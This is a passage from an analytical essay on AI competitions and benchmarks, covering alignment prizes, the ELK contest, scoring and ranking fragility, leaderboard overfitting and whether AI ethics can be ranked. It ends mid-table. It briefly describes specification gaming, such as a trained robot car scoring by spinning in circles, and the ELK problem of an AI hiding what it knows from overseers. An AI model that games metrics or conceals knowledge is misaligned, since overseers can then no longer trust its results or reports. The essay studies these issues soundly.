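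Professional winners may also have discouraged everyone else. In the first round, $4,000 of the $15,000 paid went to people the announcement lists as unaffiliated. In the second round, unaffiliated people won $1,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The rest went to researchers at universities and research organisations. Vanessa Kosoy, a professional alignment researcher, won money in both rounds and first prize in the third.

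The steep fall in entries came right after the second set of results, which fits this explanation. Some people also said they had stopped considering the prize because the winners' work was so polished, or because the winners would have done the work anyway. This explanation has the best support, but the evidence is a few volunteered comments, and the organisers did not survey the people who stopped entering.

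One reader complained that the second round's top prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was already under way. A reply pointed out that if only work prompted by the prize could win, every entrant would have to pretend that theirs was. Both have a point, because the prize's two aims conflict. Rewarding the best work favours people who already do it full time, but a prize meant to attract newcomers has to give them a chance of winning. Newcomers did respond at first. One participant reported starting serious work on alignment because the prize seemed to show that established researchers wanted amateurs' ideas, not for the money. Another hadn't realised that a blog post counted as an entry, a loss that a clearer announcement could have prevented.

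### Why did the ELK prize do better?

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows when people can't check. Suppose a thief steals a diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The owner still sees a diamond on the screen, but the AI guarding it can tell what happened and should report that the diamond is gone.

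Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals, almost twenty times as many as the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. The size of the prizes may not explain the increase, because the average payout per proposal was about $1,390, less than the $2,000 in the last round of the older prize. About 16 per cent of proposals won a full prize, roughly the same as in the older prize's first three rounds.

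Entrants may have responded to the advertised sums rather than the averages. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered up to $50,000 for a single strategy, ten times the minimum first prize in the older contest, but nobody won the full amount.

ARC's task was also more definite. The AI Alignment Prize invited technical, philosophical and strategic ideas of any kind, so entrants had to find a problem first. ARC set one problem and published a long explanation with several example strategies. It presented the contest as a good way to understand its research. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one unsuccessful entrant described spending a lot of time in apparent blind alleys but gaining a better grasp of the basics of machine learning.

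ARC also announced some winners early, after assessing the proposals that had arrived by 14 January, a month before the deadline. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. If the final total of 197 includes these 30, more than 160 came later. News that about one entrant in three had won may have encouraged others to enter, but a rush before the deadline would have produced the same pattern.

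The contrast with the AI Alignment Prize shows that a written contest on a difficult question about AI behaviour can attract far more than ten entries. It doesn't show why, because the advertised prizes, the task, the host and the early results all differed, and more people were interested in AI safety in 2022 than in 2018.

### Starter kits, free computing and a well-known host

An organiser who cannot afford $274,000 can try to make entering easier instead. The ML4CFD contest, held with the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, did this thoroughly. Entrants trained models to predict how air flows around the cross-section of a wing. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025) describes a starter kit meant for people with no background in the physics, which covered every step from loading the data to submitting. Entrants could train their models on the organisers'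 computers for free. They also had a five-week warm-up, a webinar, a help channel and 8,000 euros in prizes, of which 1,000 went to the best student entry.

About 240 people or teams registered and made 650 submissions, many of them repeat attempts. The complete leaderboard has only ten names, two of them for variants of the same method. About 4 per cent of registrations led to a ranked result, compared with one in seven of the teams that attempted the 2021 robot task. The AssetOpsBench contest for industrial agents lost teams at a similar rate, with 149 registered, 24 scored and 11 ranked.

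The help may have been useful despite the low percentage. It may have attracted many people who were only curious, and without it fewer people might have reached the leaderboard. To measure its effect, the organisers would have needed a similar contest without it. Yagoubi and colleagues reason that the materials were probably not an obstacle, since most of the questions they received were about other things. But people who gave up on the starter kit early may never have asked a question.

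The household-robot contest also supplied ready-made code, but its entrants still had to devise a set of ethical rules and program them. In the 2024 Concordia contest, on cooperation between agents, entrants could modify an example agent as a first attempt. The agents acted in text simulations, and a language model supplied most of their everyday knowledge. The robot team, by contrast, had to program in the fact that chocolate is dangerous for dogs, which a language model would already have supplied.

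The hosts and the publicity differed too. Concordia was part of NeurIPS, whose participants build such systems professionally, and Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation backed it. The robot contest belonged to a smaller conference, and Robohub's notice appeared only sixteen days before the judging. The typical entrant in the biomedical survey had already worked 60 hours by about that stage.

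Prize money is unlikely to explain most of the difference, since only 16 per cent of biomedical entrants thought it important. The late notice and the amount of work are more plausible causes, but all of this is guesswork. Language models improved enormously in the three years between the two contests, and almost every difference favoured Concordia, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison how much any one difference contributed.

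### Does disputed scoring put people off?

The robot contest may also have lost entrants because nobody could be sure what counted as a good answer. A team that can't predict how the judges will score can't estimate p in the formula, or tell whether another twenty hours of work would raise it. Entering could also put a team's reputation at risk, since coming last may expose its moral judgement to public criticism, rather than just showing that its method is weak, as in an image software contest.

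Some indirect evidence supports this. Eisenmann and colleagues found that highly ranked teams stood out for building their methods around the scoring measure and for studying their failures. The robot teams had a rubric but could not calculate their own scores. In the 2022 survey, 15 per cent of respondents said that checking the contest's design, including its scoring, was one of their main activities before they decided to submit.

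Dissatisfaction with scoring is common even where the answers are less controversial. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, surveyed 295 people about biomedical competitions, and 92 per cent agreed that the design of such contests should improve. Many worried about the quality of the reference answers and the choice of scoring measures. However, the survey did not show that these concerns kept anyone from entering, and biomedical contests have continued to attract entrants.

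The two alignment prizes are evidence against the guess, at least in its simple form. Their judges also relied on their own opinions, yet one prize received about 40 entries and the other 197. Unpredictable judging evidently does not deter everyone from submitting a piece of writing. It may deter more people when they have to build a system, because they risk more work.

ELK entrants could also test their ideas before submitting them. ARC wanted a strategy it could find no counterexample to, so entrants could look for counterexamples themselves and repair their proposals. A robot team could look for cases where its robot fails, but could not always tell whether a case was a failure. For example, if the robot refuses to bring the daughter her own jewellery while the baby is in the room, some judges will see a failure and others a sensible precaution.

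## What makes a competition ranking unreliable?

A researcher who tests a new method outside a competition chooses the data, the rival methods and the measure of success, and can keep adjusting them until the method looks good. Competitions remove most of this freedom because the organisers set the rules in advance, every team faces the same test, and the teams cannot see the part of the test that decides the final scores.

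Sculley and colleagues argue that such contests are the best way to evaluate modern AI systems. They are current and former Kaggle staff, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Language models learn from internet text, so later models may have seen the answers to any published test. If a thousand teams attempt a new test at the same time, it is equally new to all of them. Kaggle can also run the entries on its own machines without network access, so the questions don't leak. For the Konwinski Prize, on fixing software faults, the organisers froze the entries for three months and then tested them on problems reported in that time.

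Results from a good contest can also apply outside it. In the OpenVaccine contest, teams predicted how quickly mRNA vaccines break down, and improved on the best existing predictions by 25 per cent in four weeks. The hosts later found that the winning methods worked on RNA sequences much longer than those in the contest.

But a hidden test is only useful if the questions don't give away the answers. In the Kaggle contest on radio signals from space, the organisers added artificial alien signals to real telescope recordings and matched the averages. However, they had generated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision, which left a tiny difference that was enough to tell the two kinds of recording apart. The household-robot contest could have had a similar leak if every unacceptable request had come from the boyfriend. A robot that refused him and obeyed everyone else would have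 scored perfectly without any rule about bleach.

### The AssetOpsBench challenge

A ranking can also be unreliable when nothing leaks. The 2025 AssetOpsBench challenge tested AI agents on maintaining industrial equipment. A typical request was to list which faults in a cooling unit its temperature sensors could detect. Few people would object to such a task on moral grounds, so the contest shows what can go wrong even without disagreement about values.

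The contest had two tracks. In the planning track, teams improved how an agent divides a task into steps. In the execution track, they improved how it carries out a fixed plan. All the agents used the same language model, so differences in their scores came mainly from the teams' own work.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* records 300 attempts, of which 234 ran to completion and 53 failed the technical checks. Only 11 of the 149 registered teams had scores in both tracks, which the final ranking required. Industry professionals made up 28 per cent of registered members but 6 of the 11 ranked teams, while master's and doctoral students made up 22 per cent of members and none of the ranked teams. The ranking therefore reflects who could get an agent through the platform's checks as well as who had the best ideas.

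The organisers calculated the scores in two steps:

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

final score = 0.4 × planning + 0.6 × execution

The public and hidden scores each came from 11 scenarios, which an agent either passed or failed. T-match was an additional semantic score. The top two teams, which the retrospective labels C and A, finished very close together:

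| | Team C | Team A | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 56.528 | 60.049 | A by 3.521 |
| Execution | 57.318 | 54.593 | C by 2.725 |
| Final score, execution weighted 60% | 57.002 | 56.775 | C by 0.227 |
| Final score, equal weights | 56.923 | 57.321 | A by 0.398 |

Team C wins only if execution counts for more than about 56.4 per cent. The organisers gave it 60 per cent because they considered execution harder and more relevant to real use. That is a good reason to give it more than half, but not a reason to choose 60 per cent over 55 per cent, and team A would have won at 55.

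Team C's lead was also small compared with the value of one scenario. Each scenario was worth about 9.09 points out of 100, so passing one hidden planning scenario added 9.09 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 1.09 points, to the final score, almost five times the lead. Team A passed six of the 11 hidden planning scenarios and would have won the contest if it had passed one more.

The formula also contained a mistake. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1. T-match was supposed to carry a tenth of the weight, but it contributed only 0.045 points to team C's execution score (0.6 × 72.73 + 0.3 × 45.45 + 0.1 × 0.45). On the intended scale, team A would have won by 0.126. The mistake also affected the third prize, which the winners took by 0.001 points. Without t-match, the teams in third and fourth place would have tied, apart from rounding.

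To see how much these choices mattered, the organisers recalculated the ranking for 80 combinations of execution weight and t-match scale. Team C kept first place in only 44 per cent of them. However, the execution weights ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and few organisers would run two tracks and then ignore one. At 100 per cent, the team that officially came ninth would have won. The 44 per cent is therefore not the probability that the right team won. The change of winner between weights of 60 and 55 per cent is stronger evidence that the result was fragile, because both weights are reasonable.

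### Public and hidden scores

Public execution scores were poor predictors of hidden ones, with a rank correlation of −0.13, compared with 0.69 in planning. Team C led the public execution table with eight of 11 scenarios but passed only five hidden ones. Two other teams passed five public scenarios and seven hidden ones.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* concludes that the public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance. That conclusion is too strong for a correlation based on 13 entries. By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with anything from a strong negative correlation to a positive one of about 0.45. The public scores may have been somewhat informative, but they were not reliable enough to pick a winner.

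Chance alone can produce changes like these. An agent that passes 60 per cent of such scenarios in the long run will pass between five and eight of a set of 11 nearly 80 per cent of the time. A team three scenarios behind the public leader could easily be just as good.

Teams also had trouble telling whether their work was helping. In the planning track, an entry equivalent to the organisers' own template achieved the highest public score, 72.73. Another entry, with a prompt about twelve times as long, got the same public score and beat it by only one hidden scenario.

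### Resampling the scenarios

Organisers who have kept the result of every entry on every scenario can check how far the ranking depended on the choice of scenarios. *Competitions in AI* does this with the resampling method introduced earlier, which statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many scenarios as the contest had, allowing repeats, and rank the entries on them by the official rules. The paper does this 10,000 times.
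2. Count how often each entry comes first. The middle 95 per cent of its scores give a range of uncertainty.
3. Compare the most frequent winner with each rival. Treat the two as tied unless the rival equals or beats it in fewer than 5 per cent of the draws. With many rivals the threshold is stricter, because one of them is more likely to look worse by bad luck.

Suppose two household robots face five scenarios:

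| Scenario | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Beer for the daughter | Pass | Pass |
| Bleach for the baby | Pass | Pass |
| Chocolate near the dog | Pass | Fail |
| Police papers for the boyfriend | Pass | Fail |
| Water for the daughter | Fail | Pass |

Robot A wins four to three. But one possible draw contains the beer, the bleach and the chocolate once each and the water twice, and on that draw robot B wins four to three. Over all possible draws, A comes first about 62 per cent of the time, B 19 per cent, and they tie in the rest. Five scenarios are too few to say that A is better.

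Larger contests can have the same problem. The SAT Competition ranks programs that search for ways to make complicated logical formulas true. Anyone can check a proposed solution, which leaves little room for dispute about the answers. The 2016 main track had 29 programs and 500 formulas, yet the official winner came first in only 38 per cent of the draws. Sixteen programs came first in at least one draw, and the statistical test put 17 in a tie for first place.

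The paper also reports the effect of removing one formula at a time, which is 0.2% of the test. This changed the ranking in 164 of the 500 cases, though many of these changes presumably involved programs far down the list, where a swap matters little. In 36 cases, it changed the order of the top three.

Other contests had more stable rankings. In one track of a 2014 contest for planning software, the leading program came first in 84 per cent of the draws, and no single removal changed the top three. That track had only 280 test problems, but the gaps between its leading entries were presumably wider.

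The bootstrap draws only from scenarios that the organisers wrote, so it cannot show how the ranking would change with kinds of request they didn't think of. It also treats scenarios as independent, so if ten of twenty household scenarios are versions of the beer request, the ranking may look stable because the draws keep repeating the same question.

### The review of medical imaging contests

Many of these problems were already documented in medicine. Maier-Hein and colleagues reviewed 150 biomedical imaging contests held through 2016, with 549 tasks in total. Most tasks asked software to outline something in an image, such as an organ in a scan. The median number of test cases was 20.

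The organisers often left out information that readers need to judge the results. The review listed 53 relevant details, and organisers reported 64 per cent of them for the median task. For two thirds of the tasks, they did not describe how people had produced the reference outlines that the software was supposed to match.

Maier-Hein and colleagues then recalculated the rankings for 56 outlining tasks from 2015. One common measure is the largest distance between the software's outline and the reference. A variant leaves out the largest 5 per cent of distances, so that one stray point doesn't ruin the score. Both measures are sensible, but they penalise different mistakes. In one task, the program that came last of ten on the standard measure came first on the variant.

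Rankings also depended on which expert drew the reference outlines. Where several experts had outlined the same images, the researchers could make 13 comparisons between pairs of experts. Switching from one expert to the other changed the ranking in 15 to 62 per cent of these comparisons, depending on the measure. The experts differed this much even though an organ has a real edge that doesn't depend on their opinions.

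The most worrying finding was that some contests averaged only the cases a team submitted, so a team could improve its average by leaving out its worst ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 losing programs would each have come first if it alone had submitted only its most plausible results. In 9 per cent of the tasks, any team could have won this way. The calculation doesn't show that any team did this, but 82 per cent of all the tasks had no published rule on missing results. A household contest would also need a rule for scenarios in which a robot crashes or gives no answer. If the organisers drop those scenarios from the average, a robot that freezes at every difficult request could beat one that attempts them all.

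The review led to new reporting rules. MICCAI, the main conference for these contests, tested a structured proposal form for its 2018 events. Organisers had to fill in at least 90 per cent of 40 essential items, including the ranking method and the treatment of missing data. All 16 proposals covered at least 98 per cent, whereas reports on earlier tasks had typically covered 53 per cent of the same items. The form improved reporting but could not make the rankings stable, because an organiser can fully describe a fragile scoring rule and still use it. However, outsiders can at least see the rule before the contest and object.

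### Tuning to the leaderboard

Entrants who see their scores during a contest can also climb the ranking by luck. Suppose a team submits 50 versions of equal quality, and chance moves their public scores up or down by about one point. On average, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 2.2 points above the versions' true level. The team will probably choose the version with that score and rise in the ranking without having improved anything.

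*Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes an entrant called Lubozs, who finished first on a contest's public leaderboard but seventh on the private one. Lubozs had used a program to submit slightly altered versions of an entry five times a day, the maximum the platform allowed. The organisers learned this from the competitor's blog, not from the platform or its forum.

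Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found that Kaggle's public rankings have predicted the private ones well, though one might expect overfitting to ruin most public rankings. In a related study, Recht and colleagues (2019) tested image-recognition models on new pictures after researchers had reused the same benchmark for years, and the order of the models hardly changed. Sculley and colleagues, who cite the Roelofs study, write that the lack of overfitting deeply surprised them.

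Two rankings can correlate almost perfectly and still have different winners, so the case of Lubozs is consistent with these findings. Kaggle's public leaderboards are therefore good evidence of which teams are strong, but less reliable for identifying the best one.

With only 11 public scenarios, luck matters much more. AssetOpsBench allowed each team 50 attempts, took its best public entry in each track, and gave the public score twice the weight of the hidden one, so a lucky public score could affect the final ranking. In planning, the average score fell by 11.3 points from the public scenarios to the hidden ones, which may reflect luck, harder hidden questions, or both.

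### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A hidden test can still reward the wrong skill. The Global Wheat Challenge of 2020, which drew over 2,200 competitors on Kaggle, asked for software that could find wheat heads in photographs from anywhere in the world. The training pictures came from Europe and North America and the test pictures from Asia and Australia, so this seemed to be a good test of whether the software worked in new places.

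About three quarters of the test pictures in the 2020 Global Wheat Challenge came from one Japanese collection, and the score gave every picture the same weight. *Global Wheat Challenge 2020* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the scores so that every collection counted equally. The runner-up moved to first, the ninth-placed entry rose to second, and the official winner dropped to third. The entry that had placed third fell below hundredth. The researchers had also corrected label errors and rewritten the scoring code, so the new weights may not explain all of the changes in rank.

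David and colleagues also tried the official runner-up, the strongest entry under the new weights, on 27 further collections, and it beat a standard method on only 16. The contest's software was better on average, but much of the improvement didn't carry over to new fields. An ethics contest could easily make the same mistake. If 75 of 100 household scenarios are about dangerous objects, a robot that handles those well will beat one that is better at privacy, fairness and everything else.

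Sometimes an entry scores well without doing the task. The AI Driving Olympics of 2018 was a contest for small robot cars in a model town. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (Zilly, Tani and colleagues, 2019) reports about 2,000 submissions from around 110 people. The main measure was distance travelled, which the organisers at first calculated from speed alone, so one entry in the task with obstacles got a high score by spinning in a circle.

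Daniele (2023), in *Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms*, blames a badly specified measure, which let an entry raise its score by driving in circles. The trick came from reinforcement learning, which keeps whatever raises the score, so the entrant did not need to think of it or intend to cheat. The final rules measured distance along the lane, so driving in circles no longer counted.

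This failure was easy to spot because anyone watching the car can see that it isn't going anywhere. Gaming is harder to identify when the task is to behave well, and Melting Pot, the contest on cooperation, had a version of this problem too. A household robot that asks the mother before every delivery could score highly for safety, but judges would disagree about whether it was exploiting the rubric or being careful.

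The driving contest's organisers ran the five best lane-following entries on real cars, which helped protect the ranking. Vincent Mai, a finalist, found that settings chosen to do well in the simulator worked poorly on a real car. A contest held entirely in simulation would have rewarded those settings.

### What a single prize does to the entries

If only first place wins a prize, entrants may do better by submitting something other than their best work. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. The organisers square the difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) and give the prize to the lowest score. If everyone says 70 per cent, all ten tie, and each has a one in ten chance of winning the draw for the prize.

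Now one forecaster says 71 per cent instead of 70. If it rains, this forecast is the closest and wins outright, so its chance of winning is now 70 per cent. Its expected error rises only from 0.2100 to 0.2101. The others have the same incentive and may go to 72 or 75, so the organisers end up with forecasts that the forecasters themselves don't believe.

*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the combination of a single prize and noisy outcomes. Rain either falls or doesn't, so one day's weather is little evidence of whether 70 per cent was a good forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the forecasters know, no one could gain by exaggerating while the others stayed honest if the organisers could score forecasts against the true probability. Organisers never know that probability, so they suggest estimating it from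 the forecasts of the most accurate competitors.

Noise also helps weaker entrants win without cheating. If an event with a 5 per cent chance happens, a careful forecaster who said 6 per cent gets a very poor score, while someone who carelessly said 40 per cent does much better. This luck averages out over many questions, but when there are few questions and many entrants, some mediocre entrant is likely to be lucky on most of the questions.

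The same incentive can affect which AI agent a team submits. A team might have one agent that always scores 70, and another that scores 80 a quarter of the time and 50 otherwise. The second agent is much worse, with an average of 57.5, and few people would want it in their home. But if the strongest rival will score 75, only the second agent can win, with a 25 per cent chance. A team that cares only about first prize should therefore submit the second agent.

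Spreading the prize money widely may not always be best. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which people divide their effort between creative work and routine work, such as trying many settings. Competition in the model leads weaker entrants to do too much routine work, because routine work raises their scores without requiring expertise. Giving more of the money to the top finishers reduces the problem there by making creative work more worthwhile.

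Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to count creative and routine techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle contests. Stronger participants used about 50 per cent more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine ones. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that competition caused the pattern, because the scripts contain no evidence of how the same people would have worked without rivals.

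The model also implies that if AI tools become good enough at the routine work, all entrants will rely on them, their scores will converge, and the ranking will no longer show who has more expertise. The Kaggle scripts can't test this prediction because they predate the spread of ChatGPT.

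## Can ethical behaviour be ranked when people disagree about ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical, or whether one system is more ethical than another. Competitions usually rank entries on a benchmark, so the argument applies to them too. If it is right, ethics contests have a fault that organisers can't repair, unlike a leaking test set or a badly weighted formula.

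### The argument against ethical benchmarks

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark needs a correct answer for each case, so that researchers can compare the system's answer with it.
2. In a benchmark for ethics, the correct answer would have to be the morally right one.
3. The available data record what people say about moral cases, which may differ from what is right.
4. Researchers who treat such data as correct are assuming that moral facts exist and that we can know them. Both assumptions are open to dispute.
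5. Even if moral facts exist, no set of test cases covers everything a system may meet in the real world.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars. Participants see an unavoidable accident and choose the more acceptable of two outcomes, which might mean sparing people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, or people of higher or lower social status. Researchers could turn the survey into a benchmark by scoring a system on how closely its choices match the average response. Researchers have tested language models on these dilemmas, for example in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*.

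If most participants preferred to save the person of higher status, a car that did the same would score better than one that ignored status. The score would measure the car's agreement with the participants, but few people would accept it as evidence that the car is more ethical. The survey's creators presented it as a description of opinion, but LaCroix and Luccioni point out that several of them later used the data to propose a voting-based system for ethical decisions.

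They also object to dilemmas as test material. In one well-known case, a bystander can pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge. A utilitarian who counts only deaths would sacrifice the one person in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push.

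Philosophers choose such dilemmas because moral theories and intuitions conflict over them, so a test designer who marks one answer as correct has taken a side. LaCroix and Luccioni go further and say that the dilemmas have no right answer by design. That is too strong, since the utilitarian and the Kantian each think there is one.

### Which claim does the argument need?

Three claims could support the argument: that there are no moral truths, that we don't know them, and that a survey of opinion doesn't supply them.

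The claim about surveys is enough to rule out the Moral Machine as a benchmark for ethics, and it is the easiest to defend. Majorities have approved of slavery, and hardly anyone now thinks their approval made it right. Even a philosopher who thinks moral truth depends on people can accept the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in metaethics* (2017) describes a view on which moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. On this view, those truths are still meant to be independent of our actual judgements, which are all a survey collects.

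Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that a survey may not even supply a consistent standard. Suppose three judges consider the case of Mohammed, the care-home resident who wants his cigarettes, and agree that the robot should refuse only if smoking would seriously harm him and the decision belongs to the home.

| | Would it seriously harm him? | Is it the home's decision? | Should the robot refuse? |
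|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for refusing, and a different majority votes against refusing. If the organisers scored both reasons and verdicts by majority vote, their answer key would contradict itself.

LaCroix and Luccioni say only that researchers assume moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They don't claim that there are no moral truths, which, if true, would make a benchmark for ethics impossible. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 62 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism, according to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*. The survey doesn't settle whether realism is true,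 but it means that critics of benchmarks can't take anti-realism for granted.

In a 2022 draft, LaCroix and Luccioni wrote that research on the nature of morality would show why benchmarking ethics is impossible. In the same passage of the published version, they say only that this research will show how much researchers take for granted. They conclude in both versions that such a benchmark is impossible. But an unproven assumption only makes a benchmark's claims unjustified, which is a weaker conclusion than that the benchmark is impossible.

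Gaps in our moral knowledge would rule out a benchmark only if we knew almost nothing about right and wrong. The organisers need correct answers only for the cases they include, and someone who is unsure about Mohammed's cigarettes can still be sure that a robot should not carry bleach to a baby.

The remaining step, the fifth, is that no test covers every situation. The same is true of driving tests and medical exams, which are still informative. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the stakes differ, because a chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose a game. This is a good reason for caution before using the system. Suppose the organisers draw 200 scenarios at random from the requests a household robot will receive, and the robot passes them all. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, which at 20 requests a day means about two failures a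 week. But if a rival passes only 120 of the 200, the organisers can still say which robot did better.

Organisers may therefore still have something to measure, even if the argument is right. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that a benchmark for social conventions may be possible, and they recommend that researchers talk about values instead of ethics and say whose values they mean. Much of the dispute is about the label, but the label matters because a family may trust a robot with a baby more readily if it is called "ethical" than if it is described as agreeing with most of the people surveyed.

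### Four challenges for test designers

Dennis and colleagues want researchers to build a shared benchmark despite these problems, and they set out four challenges.

Researchers must decide what to evaluate. A system facing a moral choice has to identify its options, assess them, compare them and pick one, and a test could score any of these abilities. With chatbots, it can even be unclear which system was tested, because a company may change the model or its hidden instructions without changing the name. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings, and repeating the test later to measure drift. A contest can freeze the teams' code, but an entry may still change if its code calls a company's model over the internet.

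Ranking answers is also hard because the quality of an answer depends on how people will use it. Dennis and colleagues discuss the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could save his life by breaking into Carla's house and taking hers. If Hal asks a chatbot for advice, he still makes the decision himself, whereas a robot that broke into the house would be acting on its own, and it may be wrong for a machine to do what would be right for a person. The same answer, "take the insulin", could therefore deserve a high score as advice and a low one as a robot's plan.

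Designers also have to decide which moral features count. Most existing systems consider safety, and some consider privacy or psychological well-being. One system, GenEth, treats a robot's readiness for its work as an ethical matter, which affects how often the robot recharges. Dennis and colleagues think that systems should explain their choices in terms of such features, partly because people can disagree with a decision and still recognise it as competent. But not every standard fits this format. The rules of war, for example, forbid attacks on cultural heritage, and that ban does not necessarily follow from a more general value.

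The last challenge is that there is no single correct answer. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable outcomes. In Mohammed's case, a robot might offer him gum, call a nurse or explain the home's rule. Allowing a range is fairer than insisting on one response and can still rule out bad entries, but it makes good entries harder to rank because all robots within the range get the same score.

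Researchers in machine ethics, the field that designs such systems, have made several test sets. They include a small crowd-sourced collection of dilemmas, a set of problems for an eldercare robot, fifteen text adventure games with moral annotations, and a simulated electricity grid. As far as Dennis and colleagues know, nobody outside the team that made a given set uses it. They discuss representative examples and did not search systematically, so they may have missed some users. If they are right, a new contest has no established scenarios to borrow and no earlier results to compare with its own. The existing sets may also contain faults that outsiders have had no reason to look for.

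### Scoring cases that almost nobody disputes

Organisers could avoid dilemmas and test basic competence. Dennis and colleagues note that potential users mostly have simpler worries, such as whether a household robot will interrupt its task to stop a child falling down the stairs. Almost everyone agrees that it should, so organisers don't need a theory of ethics to score such a test.

Cases with obvious answers may be too easy to show which entries are better if the description points out the problem. But recognising the problem can be hard even when the answer is obvious. Suppose the organisers tell a robot to carry the laundry upstairs, and its camera shows forty objects and a toddler on the top step. A robot that would answer correctly if asked about the toddler may still walk past. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that test the ethics of language models and found only one that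 gave models a raw stream of information instead of a case with the relevant details already picked out.

Irrelevant details can also create differences between systems. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) cite a study in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

However, people who agree on every case may still disagree about the ranking. Suppose that in 100 scenarios, robot A makes one mistake, bringing bleach to a baby, and robot B makes five, each time refusing someone a glass of water. Everyone agrees that all six are mistakes. Robot A scores 99 and robot B scores 95, but most parents would rather have robot B. To put B first, the organisers have to decide how much more weight to give the bleach mistake than the water ones, and people can dispute the weights. The ranking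 is the same whatever the weights only if one robot makes all of the other's mistakes and some more.

Organisers also have to choose whose agreement counts. If they keep only the scenarios on which 95 of 100 people from one city agree, people elsewhere may still object. They would lose cases like the daughter's jewellery, where a thoughtful robot might do better than a crude one. A ranking on undisputed cases could show which entry avoids more obvious wrongs in situations like those in the test, but not which entry handles hard cases best.

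### Scoring conformity to a stated standard

If the organisers publish a rule book, they can judge whether an entry follows it instead of whether the entry is right. This fits LaCroix and Luccioni's advice to say what the values are and whose they are. A published rule book also lets entrants estimate their scores before they submit.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish applying a norm from matching public opinion. Matching opinion means predicting P(j | q, π), the share of a population π that would give each judgement j on a question q. Applying a norm means starting from a theory T and producing a judgement, with a justification that follows from T's principles and the relevant facts. A system can do either without the other. One system might correctly predict that 60 per cent of parents would let a seventeen-year-old have a beer, but be unable to apply the local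 drinking law. Another might apply the law perfectly and reach a different judgement from those parents.

Kierans and colleagues show that researchers sometimes confuse these tasks. One benchmark defines moral reasoning partly as applying principles, but bases its scores on Moral Foundations Theory, which describes what people tend to care about, such as harm or fairness. Two systems could get the same score for concern about harm and still act very differently. A utilitarian system would add up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian one would refuse to use one person merely as a means of preventing harm to others.

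A moral theory is much harder to use as a rule book than a drinking law is. Kierans and colleagues found no shared dataset of what each theory requires in particular cases, so each team writes its own. The same system may then score well under one team's version of utilitarianism and badly under another's.

Simpler standards can also conflict with themselves. *Governing AI through character*, a paper on the texts in which Anthropic describes how its AI should behave, notes that terms like "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" can clash in a single case. Suppose the daughter asks the robot not to tell her mother that she has been crying, and the mother then asks whether she is all right. A robot that must both be honest and respect privacy needs a further rule about which comes first, and whoever writes that rule settles the disagreement for everyone the robot serves.

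If the rule book were clear enough, the organisers could justifiably say that one robot follows the rules more reliably than another. They could call that robot more ethical only if the rules were also good, which a clear rule like "obey the mother" is not.

### Scoring the quality of reasons

People who disagree about a verdict can often still tell a good argument from a bad one. Snoswell and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a system is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it supports them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable.

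Few researchers have scored whether systems' verdicts are reasonable. Of the 69 papers in the survey, only ten did so, while 52 compared verdicts with some reference answer. Even ten may be too high, because Snoswell and colleagues later describe that part of the task as untouched.

A model's score for its moral reasoning depends heavily on how researchers ask for that reasoning. Zhu and Lazar compared seven language models' scores on two tasks, using the same 100 cases from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for which philosophers had written scoring criteria. One task was to write a free-form analysis of each case, and the other was to list criteria for a good analysis, as the philosophers had done. Both scores measure how much of the philosophers' criteria the model's text covered.

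| Model | Free-form analysis | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
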